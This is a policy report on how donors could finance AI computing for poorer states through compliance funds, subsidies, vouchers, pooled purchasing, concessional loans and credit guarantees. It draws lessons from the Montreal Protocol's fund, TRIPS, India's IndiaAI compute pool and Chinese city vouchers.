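An Executive Committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries approves the projects. Decisions need two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each group. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* explains that this prevents either donors or recipients from dominating. Either group can block a project, and even if all seven donors support one, they need the votes of four recipients to approve it. The full meeting of the treaty's members uses a similar rule when it votes on money.

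That meeting sets the Fund's budget every three years, in a decision called a replenishment, after an expert panel estimates how much money developing countries will need to comply. The Multilateral Fund gives its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, as $160 million, while the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) gives $240 million. The higher figure includes $80 million that donors offered to add if China and India joined. Donors thus made part of the funding depend on who joined, and AI negotiators might have to do the same.

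By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the panel, and 87 percent of the projects were complete. The average project cost about $420,000. Approvals averaged about $125 million a year over 35 years.

The world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The Multilateral Fund was only partly responsible, because rich countries, which had been the largest users, paid for their own conversions, and chemical companies developed substitutes that they were keen to sell. But the early accessions of China and India are good evidence that the Fund's money brought in reluctant states. The Fund also paid for real conversions in the countries it supported.

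The Fund has sometimes had to pay to convert the same factory more than once. Many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs as well. Under rules circulated by the Ozone Secretariat, firms that had already converted to HFCs can receive money for another conversion on the same terms as firms converting for the first time. By October 2026 the Fund had approved $174.5 million for initial HFC plans in 91 countries, and almost all members had met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

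Donors have recently agreed to give less. In November 2026 the members set a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, but $335 million of this is left over from earlier budgets. The remaining $360 million is new money, down sharply from $525.6 million for 2024 to 2026 and less than in any three-year period since 1994, even before inflation. The expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the budget covers between 41 and 57 percent of it. The Secretariat calls the sum adequate, and donors could reasonably ask why the Fund needed more when it had money unspent. But many delegates did not think the sum was adequate, as EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports.

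#### Compliance in both directions

The Fund generally pays for national phase-out plans in instalments. A country receives the next instalment after showing that it has met its targets. If it misses them, its agreement with the Fund usually allows a deduction.

The treaty also protects the recipients. According to the Ozone Secretariat's text of *Article 5*, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the promised finance and technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the Secretariat that inadequate help prevents it from complying. Nobody may then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members meet to consider the case. Developing countries also had ten extra years before the original limits on CFCs applied to them.

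These rules did not prevent cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had risen after production was supposed to have ended. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although the Multilateral Fund had paid China to close its CFC industry. Scientists found the problem through air samples after official reports had missed it, and emissions fell after China took action against illegal producers. The atmosphere also still contains more HFC-23, an exceptionally strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain.

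### Intellectual property

The TRIPS agreement, in force since 1995, sets minimum standards for patents, copyright and other intellectual property in all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Poorer countries own few patents, so they expected the agreement to make them pay more for technology. Article 66.2 was a concession to the poorest of them, under which developed members "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to least-developed members. The United Nations lists about forty countries as least developed, a group that partly overlaps with the World Bank's low-income group.

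The word "shall" makes the duty binding, and WTO ministers confirmed in 2001 that it was mandatory. But governments only have to offer incentives, so they can comply even if no technology is transferred. The article does not define technology transfer or set a minimum size for the incentives, so a tax break that no company uses could qualify.

In 2003 the WTO's members tried to strengthen Article 66.2 of TRIPS by requiring developed countries to report every year on what they had done. Suerie Moon's *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (2008) examined the reports from 1999 to 2007 and found that countries reported irregularly and defined technology transfer differently. Many of the programmes they listed targeted least-developed countries barely or not at all. The study covered only what governments reported, so some useful transfers may have gone unrecorded, but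 it established that the reports gave recipients little means of checking whether donors had kept their promise. In 2018 the least-developed members were still asking what counted as an incentive.

WTO members have repeatedly postponed the date by which least-developed countries must apply most of TRIPS, which is now July 2034. The delay is valuable to these countries, perhaps more valuable than Article 66.2. But it also means that rich countries have received little from them in return for the promised incentives, and can lose little by neglecting those incentives.

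The Montreal Protocol also has a broad clause on technology transfer, which would probably have worked no better on its own. But the protocol's Multilateral Fund could pay for licences and royalties. A company with a patent on a substitute chemical could license it to a factory in Kenya at a commercial price, so the transfer didn't depend on the company's generosity.

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposes a global AI hub to build skills, help transfer technology and coordinate assistance, modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network. A hub could settle some of the questions that Article 66.2 left open, such as what a country needs and who has already offered it, but it would not by itself pay for any computing.

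### How AI computing compares

| | Nuclear energy | Ozone protection | Intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty to pay? | Duty to cooperate, but most assistance money is voluntary | Yes, in fixed shares of a total renegotiated every three years | Duty to offer incentives, with no sum |
| Measurable cost? | No agreed measure of need | Yes, for the most part | No |
| Did aid depend on compliance? | Rarely | Yes, and compliance also depended on aid | No |
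| Dangerous uses? | Yes, for a narrow group of items | Few, and the aid removed a hazard | Not usually |

The three proposed AI agreements so far resemble the weaker earlier treaties, because none fixes what rich members must pay towards poorer members' computing. An AI treaty could copy the ozone formula, in which donors have fixed shares of an agreed total. That would help more than strong wording, since TRIPS has strong wording and the NPT has a clear promise, but neither sets required payments.

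Even the ozone formula guarantees money for only three years at a time. A state with a five-year loan would go through one or two replenishments before its last instalment, and donors could cut the budget at each. A cautious fund would therefore collect the full amount before the state signed. The Multilateral Fund's original terms, published by the Ozone Secretariat, similarly forbade commitments before contributions arrived.

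The members who set up the Multilateral Fund called the amount of money needed "predictable" in a preamble published by the Ozone Secretariat. They had some reason to, because the chemicals were listed, the factories that used them were known, and the work would end when the last factory converted.

The price of a computing system is easy to establish, since buyers can get quotations for machines and rental prices are public. The total need is much harder to estimate and has no natural end, because people find more uses for AI as it improves and the machines need replacing after several years. One $100 million system for each of 70 poorer states would cost $7 billion, more than the Multilateral Fund has approved in its history, and the expense would recur with each new generation of hardware. Negotiators could make the cost predictable by promising a fixed amount of computing, as vaccine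 programmes can promise a number of doses.

An AI fund could follow the ozone treaty fairly closely in linking aid to compliance. It could release rented computing in monthly or yearly instalments and stop if a state broke its safeguards. It could also give recipients half the votes on whether a breach had occurred, which would address some of the complaints about great powers judging everyone else.

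Two features of the ozone system would be difficult to copy. Air samples can reveal a hidden CFC factory from far away, but an AI agreement has no equivalent. Inspectors can count declared chips and measure a site's electricity use, but these checks reveal little about what a model is for. An AI agreement also could not easily excuse a state from its duties when donors fail to pay, because an unguarded cluster of advanced chips could cause serious harm in a week, while another year of CFC use at a refrigerator factory causes limited harm. A workable compromise might excuse the state from costly reporting but keep the guards and the chip registry, with enough money paid in advance to maintain both.

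**Dangerous uses.** AI computing is closest to nuclear technology in its potential for misuse, though the danger depends heavily on the quantity. Each ozone grant reduced the amount of a harmful chemical in the world, whereas a computing grant adds to the number of places where someone could misuse powerful chips, just as a reactor grant could add a new store of uranium. Chips are safer in one respect, because they lose much of their value within a decade, while highly enriched uranium stays dangerous for longer than any treaty will last. But a supplier that takes back its chips does not recover the models trained on them, since those can be copied to a disk.

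The history of the reactor fuel suggests two cheap precautions. Suppliers should provide the least dangerous equipment that does the job. For many poorer states, that would be enough chips to run and adapt models but too few to train frontier ones. The original agreement should also say who pays to remove the hardware at the end. The United States eventually paid to remove poorer countries' fuel, but there would have been less to remove, and the work would have gone faster, if the suppliers had planned for it in 1955.

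### The problem with incremental cost

The Multilateral Fund's main rule, that it pays incremental costs, is the hardest part to transfer. The ozone treaty took something away from factory owners, and the Fund paid for the replacement, whereas a poorer state that receives AI computing gains something it did not have. Incremental cost is the extra expense compared with what the state would otherwise have spent. For a new $100 million system, it could be zero, because the agreement does not oblige anyone to buy the system, or the whole $100 million, because the state would have bought nothing. The rule does not determine which figure to use.

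It works better for costs that the safeguards themselves create. Suppose that the state in the $100 million example must spend $3 million on secure premises and monitoring equipment, and $1 million a year on guards, auditors and a chip registry. Suppose also that the agreement limits it to approved suppliers, who charge $10 million more than the cheapest seller. All three figures are invented. Over five years the incremental cost of compliance is $18 million:

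- $3 million for premises and equipment
- $5 million for staff and audits
- $10 million for the restriction on suppliers

An ozone-style fund would pay this $18 million and leave the state to finance the other $100 million. The payment would roughly cover the cost of joining without making computing affordable. The third item would also invite disputes, because the state could collect quotations from very cheap sellers it never meant to buy from. Giving up the right to train a frontier model would be even harder to price, since few poorer states could have afforded to train one anyway.

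Negotiators could instead use a richer borrower as the baseline. At 12 percent interest the state pays $23 million more over the life of the loan than it would at 5 percent, and a fund could cover that gap. The gap is easy to calculate without guessing what the state would have done without the treaty. But covering it would compensate the state for being poor, which the ozone treaty never promised to do. Donors agreed to pay incremental costs partly because this limited their spending to the costs created by a rule they wanted. A fund that subsidised the computing itself would need another justification, such as development or the value of having more states under safeguards, and another way to decide how much was enough.

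## Subsidies, computing vouchers and pooled purchasing

If a fund paid only for compliance, the state in the $100 million example would still have to borrow the full price of its machines. A subsidy, which is public or donated money that the buyer never repays, would cover part of that price. It helps the buyer less if sellers raise their prices, as they may when they know a customer has more to spend.

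### Forms of subsidy

The most direct form of subsidy is a hardware grant, which a state uses to buy machines that it keeps. A computing voucher gives its holder a prepaid amount of rented computing, although many Chinese cities use the name for a partial refund of a rental bill. A government can also open a public facility that charges users less than it costs to run. A vendor can lower its price for poorer customers, which is strictly a discount and not a subsidy unless a donor repays the vendor, but it has the same effect on the customer's bill.

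| Form | Who chooses the supplier | How easily support can stop | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for hardware | The state, unless the donor requires its own country's goods | Hardly at all once the donor has paid | Ageing machines and people who can run them |
| Voucher | The user, from an approved list | Within months, or at once | Trained models and skills, but no machines |
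| Below-cost public facility | The government or its operator | At the next budget | Machines, if someone pays to run them |
| Vendor's lower price | The vendor is the supplier | Whenever the vendor changes its prices | Software built for that vendor's system |

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. It finds that most researchers and start-ups need a small group of chips and good technical support more than time on a very large computer. Vouchers suit these users well, but are less suitable for a tax office or hospital whose records must stay in the country.

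Vendors tend to offer discounts early and then end them. According to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), Indian start-ups often get free vouchers from cloud companies, so computing prices are not a problem in their first year. By the second year, a start-up may have built its product around one company's cloud.

### Who keeps the money

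Economists call the division of a subsidy between buyers and sellers its incidence. It depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. For a modest subsidy that goes to every buyer in a competitive market:

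buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The formula follows because sales and purchases must stay equal. A subsidy raises the price sellers receive and lowers the price buyers pay, and the two changes add up to the subsidy. If sellers can barely increase output, they need a large price rise to produce a little more, while buyers need only a small price cut to buy it, so sellers keep most of the subsidy.

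Chips are scarce, so this example assumes a supply elasticity of only 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 1 (both figures are invented). Renters would then keep 0.2 / 1.2, or one-sixth, of the subsidy. An H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, so a 40 percent subsidy is worth about $1.10. If every renter in the world received it, the market price would rise by 92 cents to $3.66, and renters would pay $2.56 after the subsidy, a saving of 18 cents. With more time to build factories, the supply elasticity might be 4, and renters would keep 80 percent of the subsidy.

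A small group of buyers does much better, because its extra demand hardly moves the world price. If the group makes up 2 percent of the market, the sellers' share of the subsidy falls to 2 percent of five-sixths, or about 1.7 percent. The market price rises by less than 2 cents, and the subsidised buyers keep the rest of the subsidy. Lower-middle-income countries took about 2 percent of American cloud exports in 2023, so this case is the realistic one for a programme limited to poorer states. But output hardly grows, so other customers give up about five of every six extra hours that the group rents. The subsidy therefore mostly reallocates existing computing, which may be what the donor wants.

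This result assumes that every buyer pays the same price. A chip seller who negotiates with each customer can capture the subsidy by raising the price. Suppose a ministry would pay up to $100 million for a system and a donor promises to cover 40 percent of any price. A seller without competitors could charge $166.7 million. The ministry would still pay $100 million, and the seller would collect the donor's entire $66.7 million. A fixed grant caps the amount the seller can capture, and competitive bidding reduces it further if there are several bidders. Subsidies for rented computing are easier to protect than subsidies for purchased chips, because many companies rent out the same chip model and analysts publish the going rate.

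Money also helps less when buyers have to wait for chips. Sheetal Lalwani, a founder of the Indian payments company Juspay, told reporters in October 2026 that the company wanted to spend more on chips but faced a wait of three to six months. An analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* said that China's vouchers help with cost but not with scarcity.

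### A 40 percent subsidy on the $100 million system

Suppose a donor pays 40 percent of the price and the supplier does not raise it. The state then borrows $60 million instead of $100 million, still at 12 percent. Its yearly instalment falls from $27.7 million to $16.6 million, and its total repayments from $138.7 million to $83.2 million. The saving of $55.5 million is more than twice what the state would save by borrowing the full $100 million at 5 percent.

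The subsidy also makes the loan safer. Without it, the state owed more than the cost of equivalent new hardware until the last instalment. The subsidised debt is $50.6 million after one year, when replacing the hardware would cost $67.1 million. The margin shrinks to about $2 million at the end of the third year but never disappears. A lender who had refused the original loan might accept this one.

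If the supplier raises the price to $110 million, the donor pays $44 million and the state borrows $66 million. The state is $34 million better off than it would be with no subsidy and no price rise, and the supplier gains $10 million.

The donor could instead spend its $40 million on vouchers. At $2.74 an hour, that buys 14.6 million hours on an H100, or about 330 chips running continuously for five years. The state would take on no debt and own no hardware. It would get less computing than the full system provides, but it could move to newer chips each year.

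### China's city vouchers

Chinese cities show how computing vouchers work in practice, though they have options that poorer states lack because China is an upper-middle-income country with its own chip industry. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of vouchers covering up to 30 percent of a user's rental cost, according to the municipal government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Jiemian's *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* puts the city's total at 1 billion yuan, including vouchers for models and data. News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power* reports that Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year and covers up to half the bill, or 60 percent for start-ups. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, according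 to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), though Zhejiang province has offered as much as $1.1 million.

Beijing's *算力券政策申报说明* (2026) sets different subsidy rates for different users. Research institutes working on subjects such as robotics or AI for science can recover up to half their rental costs, to a limit of 30 million yuan. The developer of a newly registered model can recover only 10 percent, up to 300,000 yuan. The city pays after the supplier has delivered the computing, so a firm needs cash or a loan to begin. Applicants must rent from unaffiliated companies, which stops a firm from billing its own subsidiary. The scheme also excludes equipment that national authorities have called insecure or advised against, which limits users' choice of supplier.

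Shanghai checks how firms use the chips. The application forms in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) require applicants to state the start and end of every job to the second, the number of chips and the size of the model. Reviewers can compare these entries with the original log files, and an applicant that breaks the rules must return the money. Jiangxi province has similar powers under rules from the Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission (2026). A multilateral AI agreement could require the same records as part of its safeguards. Because users supply these records, inspectors would need the cloud company's own records to detect careful falsification.

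Competition between cities has caused waste. *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026), an investigation by the Xinhua magazine *Outlook Weekly*, describes officials who raised their subsidies because neighbouring cities had done so. One manufacturing city in the Yangtze delta had little local need for AI computing and could not give all its vouchers away. Some companies opened branches just to collect subsidies. The manager of a state-owned data centre said the government subsidised only users, so the centre could cover its running costs but not the depreciation of its machines. The article relies on interviews and gives no national figures, so it does not show how common these problems are. Donors competing for influence in poorer states could easily cause the same problems.

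### India's subsidised pool

India, a lower-middle-income country, is a closer comparison. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, then about $1.25 billion. Private cloud companies bid to supply most of the chips, which the government does not buy itself. The lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price, and approved users order through a public website.

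The first bids averaged 115 rupees per chip-hour, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to parliament from the electronics ministry. The government promised to pay up to 40 percent of eligible users' costs, which would bring the average down to 69 rupees. PIB, the government's press office, advertises a price of 65 rupees. The blog veda.ng points out that this rate fits the less powerful chips, and that the lowest bids for an H100 in May 2025 were between 134 and 153 rupees. Even 140 rupees is about $1.50, far below the open-market rental price.

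Supply grew quickly. By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 chips, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Use lagged well behind:

| Source | Chips in the pool | Assigned or in use |
|---|---|---|
| Takshashila Institution, February 2026 | about 40,000 | 15,114 in use (38%) |
| Economic Times, as cited by veda.ng | 33,099 | 12,638 assigned (38%), 7,418 used (22%) |
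| Telecom Live, March 2026 | not given | a fifth in use |

The counts may disagree less than they seem to. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) gives the same percentage for chips "in use" as the Economic Times gives for chips assigned, so it may have counted chips that users had reserved but left idle. If so, real use was close to a fifth. The institution found just over 300 users on the website and suspected bureaucratic hurdles were the cause. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) blames slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money (a user who gets 40 percent off must still pay the other 60 percent).

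More projects have since joined, and ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million chip-hours. The chip-hour total seems to leave out some of the largest users, since the start-up Sarvam AI reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, which alone would come to about 18 million chip-hours.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that in October an official was still complaining of too little demand within India. The government plans to let suppliers sell spare computing abroad at commercial rates. For its next 10,000 chips, it will buy five years of computing time and pass it on to users as they apply. This moves the risk of weak demand from the suppliers to the taxpayer. Buying every hour would cost 25 billion rupees at the lower of the two rates the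 official gave as examples and 74 billion at the higher. The larger sum is about 70 percent of the Mission's budget.

Yet in the same month Juspay and other Indian firms were queueing for chips. The subsidised pool serves approved applicants and allocates slowly, while many commercial firms want chips of their own or cannot wait for approval. A lower price did not solve that problem, and a multilateral programme with additional safeguards checks could make it worse. Approving an institution once and then letting it draw on its voucher without a new application for each project would help.

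India has also tried to recover part of its subsidy. The government covered 987 million rupees of Sarvam's 2.47 billion rupee bill, or about 40 percent, according to press reports collected by veda.ng. In return it received debt that can convert into shares, and the state is expected to own 1 or 2 percent of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The arrangement responds to what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls value capture, the risk that private firms take most of the gain from public computing. A very successful company could repay the subsidy many times over, but most recipients will probably never be worth much.

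### Sharing across borders

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Indian officials proposed a shared platform called Maitri. The proposal came out of a working group that India chaired with Kenya and Egypt. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) describes Maitri as a voluntary, non-binding way for countries to share computing, data and models. The proposal doesn't commit any country to provide chips or money.

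At the same session, Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, doubted that countries as far apart as India and Indonesia could share machines, because signals take 50 to 100 milliseconds to travel between them. That delay matters for some live services but not for training a model, and few people would notice it in a chatbot's answer that takes several seconds. Laws that keep data inside a country are a more serious obstacle. Seow saw more promise in buyers negotiating lower prices together, and in subsidising the computing bills of charities and similar groups.

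Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan technology company Qhala, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million chip-hours a year and has about 5 percent of that. She was negotiating with the UN Development Programme and Italy for 1.5 million hours. The full 2.5 million hours equals about 285 chips running all year and would cost under $7 million at the market price of an H100. Her estimate probably covers what researchers and developers need now, but not the computing needed to serve hundreds of millions of people. If it is roughly right, a modest voucher programme could meet that need, and donors would have little reason to start with data centres.

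In one such effort, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry have already committed $10 million to an "equal compute network", according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). The full sum would buy 3.6 million hours of rented H100 time. Researchers in richer regions get similar help from their own governments. The EU's supercomputing programme, for instance, gives research projects free access and requires some of them to publish their results in return.

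### What health programmes achieved

Fabro Steibel, who directs the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, proposed a "Gavi for AI" at the same 2025 meeting where Canada presented its network. Gavi is an alliance of governments, foundations and international agencies that has paid for vaccines in poorer countries since 2000. It combines the demand of dozens of countries, an approach called pooled purchasing, and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, does most of the buying. Under Steibel's proposal, one group would raise and account for money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would distribute the purchases. The record of Gavi and other health programmes shows when large joint orders lower prices.

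An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets set standards, made before manufacturers have built enough capacity to supply it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers agreed to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return they received an extra $3.50 on early doses until their share of the fund ran out. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year could claim 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. That covered the extra payment on about 64 million doses, roughly the first fifth of the company's ten-year total.

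Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The vaccine also spread faster in Gavi's countries than a rotavirus vaccine without such a commitment. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the first two suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, had developed their vaccines for rich markets anyway and were paid too much. The money probably did more to expand production than to prompt new research. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, entered only after ten years, charging about $2 a dose.

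Under a volume guarantee, a third party promises to pay the seller for the shortfall if buyers order less than an agreed amount. Suppose a fund guarantees a cloud company sales of 10 million chip-hours at $2 each. If users buy only 8 million, the fund pays $4 million for the other 2 million.

From 2013, the Gates Foundation and several governments backed guarantees of this kind for Bayer and Merck. The companies cut the price of an implant from about $18 to $8.50. Bayer's agreement covered 27 million implants over six years, so the guarantors had up to $230 million at risk, though the actual cost was much smaller. Orders for poorer countries more than doubled. Training for health workers did not keep pace, and some women could not find one able to remove the implant.

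**Malaria drugs.** The Affordable Medicines Facility – malaria (AMFm) tested a subsidy paid to manufacturers. From 2010 it covered most of the factory price of effective combination drugs in seven African countries, and importers and shops sold the drugs through their usual channels. Tougher and colleagues (2012, *The Lancet*) surveyed shops and clinics before and after. Availability rose by 26 to 52 percentage points in all eight test areas except Niger and Madagascar, and private-sector prices fell by $1.28 to $4.82 per adult dose in six of the eight. The study had no comparison group, but the programme was probably the main cause of changes this large and fast. Several manufacturers and thousands of shops were competing, so sellers could not keep most of the subsidy.

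The low price also attracted people who did not need the drug. In a Kenyan experiment with a similar subsidy, Cohen, Dupas and Schaner (2015) found that nearly half of the subsidised pills went to people without malaria. Selling computing at 5 percent of its price would encourage similar waste, whereas India's 60 percent charge gives users a reason to ask only for what they need. The Global Fund, which ran AMFm, ended it as a separate programme after the pilot and let countries pay for the subsidy from their ordinary grants.

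**COVID-19 vaccines.** COVAX, which Gavi ran with the World Health Organization and a vaccine-research coalition, tried to buy for the whole world at once. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Rich countries signed their own contracts with manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money, and received their doses first. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in March 2021 India stopped exports to deal with its own outbreak. By the end of the year, COVAX had delivered just under half its target. It eventually supplied nearly 2 billion doses, many of them after the most dangerous period had passed.

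### What carries over to AI chips

Vaccine and implant makers lowered their prices to gain a large, reliable market. Chip makers already have more orders than they can fill. A $7 billion order would be enough to give 70 states a system each, but it is less than a fifth of the cost of a single one-gigawatt data centre, so Nvidia would have little reason to discount it. A vaccine maker with spare capacity can produce extra doses at low cost, but during a shortage Nvidia could sell any discounted chip at full price instead.

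Long contracts are also harder to write for computing than for vaccines. A vaccine dose does the same job after ten years, but on the recent trend a dollar buys 49 percent more computing each year. A price that was fair at the start could be more than three times the fair price after three years. The contract would therefore need a price that falls on a schedule or is renegotiated regularly.

COVAX shows most directly that buyers in a market with a shortage need a place in the queue as well as money. An agreement could require supplier states to have their companies set aside a small part of production for poorer members. By Stanford HAI's count, one percent of the world's AI computing equals 171,000 H100s, enough for 85 systems of 2,000 chips each. That would be a small sacrifice for the largest buyers. But a supplier state could still break its promise in an emergency, as India did with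 vaccines, and almost all leading chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer.

Pooled purchasing is more promising for rented computing, where many companies compete and India's bidding has already produced low prices. Rahul Agarwalla, an Indian investor, told Business Standard that three-year commitments help buyers get capacity but that start-ups cannot predict their needs that far ahead. A pool of countries could predict its total needs more accurately than any one member could, and members could share unused hours. A volume guarantee could also persuade a company to open a data centre in a region where it doubts there will be enough customers.

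An advance market commitment suits a product without a large market yet. One candidate is the security features that Belfield's agreement would eventually require on chips, since few customers would pay extra to have their own use restricted. Donors could promise a bonus for each secure chip that a poorer state buys. As with the vaccine, they would first have to agree on a test that the product must pass. Agreeing on a test for these features may be harder than raising the money.

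## Loans and credit guarantees

A 40 percent subsidy saves the state in the $100 million example a lot of money, but the donor never gets that money back. Donors can instead help the state borrow, either by lending to it at low interest or by promising to repay a bank if the state does not. Either option usually costs the donor much less than a subsidy, but the state must still repay the full price of its machines.

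### What cheaper interest saves

A concessional loan has easier terms than the borrower could get in the market. The interest rate may be lower, the loan may run longer, or the lender may allow a grace period, during which the borrower repays no principal (the sum borrowed).

If a development bank lends the $100 million at 4 percent instead of the market rate of 12 percent, the five equal yearly payments fall from $27.7 million to $22.5 million. This saves 19 percent, or $26.4 million over the five years. If the state borrowed the same amount for a power plant and repaid it over twenty years, the same cut in interest would lower the yearly payment by 45 percent, from $13.4 million to $7.4 million.

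The difference arises because a lower rate reduces only the interest. At 12 percent, interest makes up 28 percent of total payments on the five-year loan and 63 percent on the twenty-year one. Development banks mainly offer low-interest loans, which reduce the cost of dams and roads much more than the cost of machines that a state must pay off in five years.

### The grant element

A loan's grant element measures how generous it is. The World Bank's *Grant Element Calculations* defines it as the amount lent minus the present value of the repayments, as a share of the amount lent:

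grant element = (amount lent − present value of repayments) / amount lent

The present value of a series of payments is the sum of each payment divided by (1 + *d*)ᵗ, where *d* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the payment is due. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the five payments of $22.5 million have a present value of $97.3 million, so the grant element is 2.7 percent.

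A loan's grant element depends heavily on the discount rate. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have used 5 percent for all loans since 2013. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count of aid, uses higher rates for poorer borrowers. A loan generally counts as concessional if its grant element is at least 35 percent, according to the West African Development Bank's *Loan Concessionality*. The OECD's *Official development assistance* sets a minimum grant element for each income group.

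| Test for a loan to a government | Discount rate | Grant element of the 4 percent loan | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank | 5% | 2.7% | usually 35% |
| OECD, lower-middle-income borrower | 7% | 7.9% | 15% |
| OECD, low-income or least-developed borrower | 9% | 12.6% | 45% |
| The state's own market rate | 12% | 19.0% | none |

The last row matches the 19 percent saving and is the best measure of what the loan is worth to this state. But the loan fails every official test. To count as aid to a lower-middle-income state, a five-year loan with equal payments would need an interest rate of about 1.2 percent or less. No five-year loan to a low-income state could pass, because even an interest-free loan repaid entirely at the end would have a grant element of only 35 percent by the OECD's method and 22 percent by the IMF's.

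The OECD's discount rates are deliberately crude because market rates, though more accurate, move, and a loan could count as aid one year and not the next. The OECD's *Modernising official development assistance (ODA)* (2025) explains that donors chose "stability over precision". Before 2018 the OECD discounted every loan at 10 percent. Roodman's *On measuring loan concessionality in Official Development Assistance* points out that this let donors who could borrow cheaply lend at a profit and still report aid. Roodman considers the current method an improvement, but would drop its allowance for default except where the lender really shares the borrower's risk.

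OECD rules require the main purpose of an aid loan to be the borrower's economic development and welfare. A loan made mainly to persuade a state to accept safeguards under a multilateral AI agreement might not qualify as aid, and donors would then lose one of their usual reasons to lend.

### Loans that outlast the machines

Development banks offer long loans because the tests reward them. The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries. The table gives the terms that IDA (2026) set for dollar loans from July 2026. The grant elements are calculated using a 5 percent discount rate and assume yearly payments.

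| IDA loan | Length (years) | Grace period (years) | Yearly charge | Grant element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter-term | 12 | 6 | 0% | 37% |
| Blend, fixed rate | 25 | 5 | 2.13% | 29% |
| Regular | 31 | 6 | 1.29% | 43% |
| 40-year | 40 | 11 | 0% | 69% |

On all four loans, the state would still owe the full $100 million when its machines reached the end of their five-year life. If the recent trend continued, new hardware of equal performance would by then cost $13.6 million. With the shorter-term loan, the state would begin repaying $16.7 million a year in year seven, two years after it retired the machines. If it had borrowed another $100 million to replace them, it would owe $200 million and have one working system.

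An interest-free loan is still a good offer if the state saves for the repayments while the machines are working. If it deposits $14.6 million at the end of each of the first five years and earns 5 percent, the savings would cover every repayment up to year twelve. Each deposit is $7.9 million less than a yearly payment on the five-year loan at 4 percent. A later government might spend the savings, so the lender could require an account that neither side can empty alone.

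The state could also take out a separate, longer loan for the parts that last. Suppose $40 million of the price is for a building, cooling and power equipment that last twenty years, and $60 million is for servers. With both loans at 4 percent, the state would pay $16.4 million a year for the first five years. After that it would owe $2.9 million a year on the longer loan, plus whatever it chose to spend on new servers.

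Some of the poorest states should not borrow for AI computing. IDA gives its poorest members grants instead of loans if it considers them at high risk of being unable to service their foreign debts.

### Three kinds of credit guarantee

Under a credit guarantee, a bank lends the money and a third party promises to repay part or all of the loan if the borrower defaults. Guarantees differ in which losses they cover.

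- A partial credit guarantee covers a fixed share of the loss, whatever caused the default.
- A partial risk guarantee covers losses only from named causes, usually something the government did. It overlaps with political risk insurance.
- A first-loss guarantee covers all losses up to a limit, and the lender bears the rest.

The table applies each to a $100 million loan to a private company that runs a data centre and defaults before repaying anything. The lender seizes and sells the machines, and its loss is the amount still unpaid after the sale.

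| Guarantor pays ($ million) | Too few customers, machines sell for $20 million | Too few customers, machines sell for $70 million | Government breaks its contract, machines sell for $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, 50 percent | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Partial risk, full cover for broken contracts | 0 | 0 | 80 |
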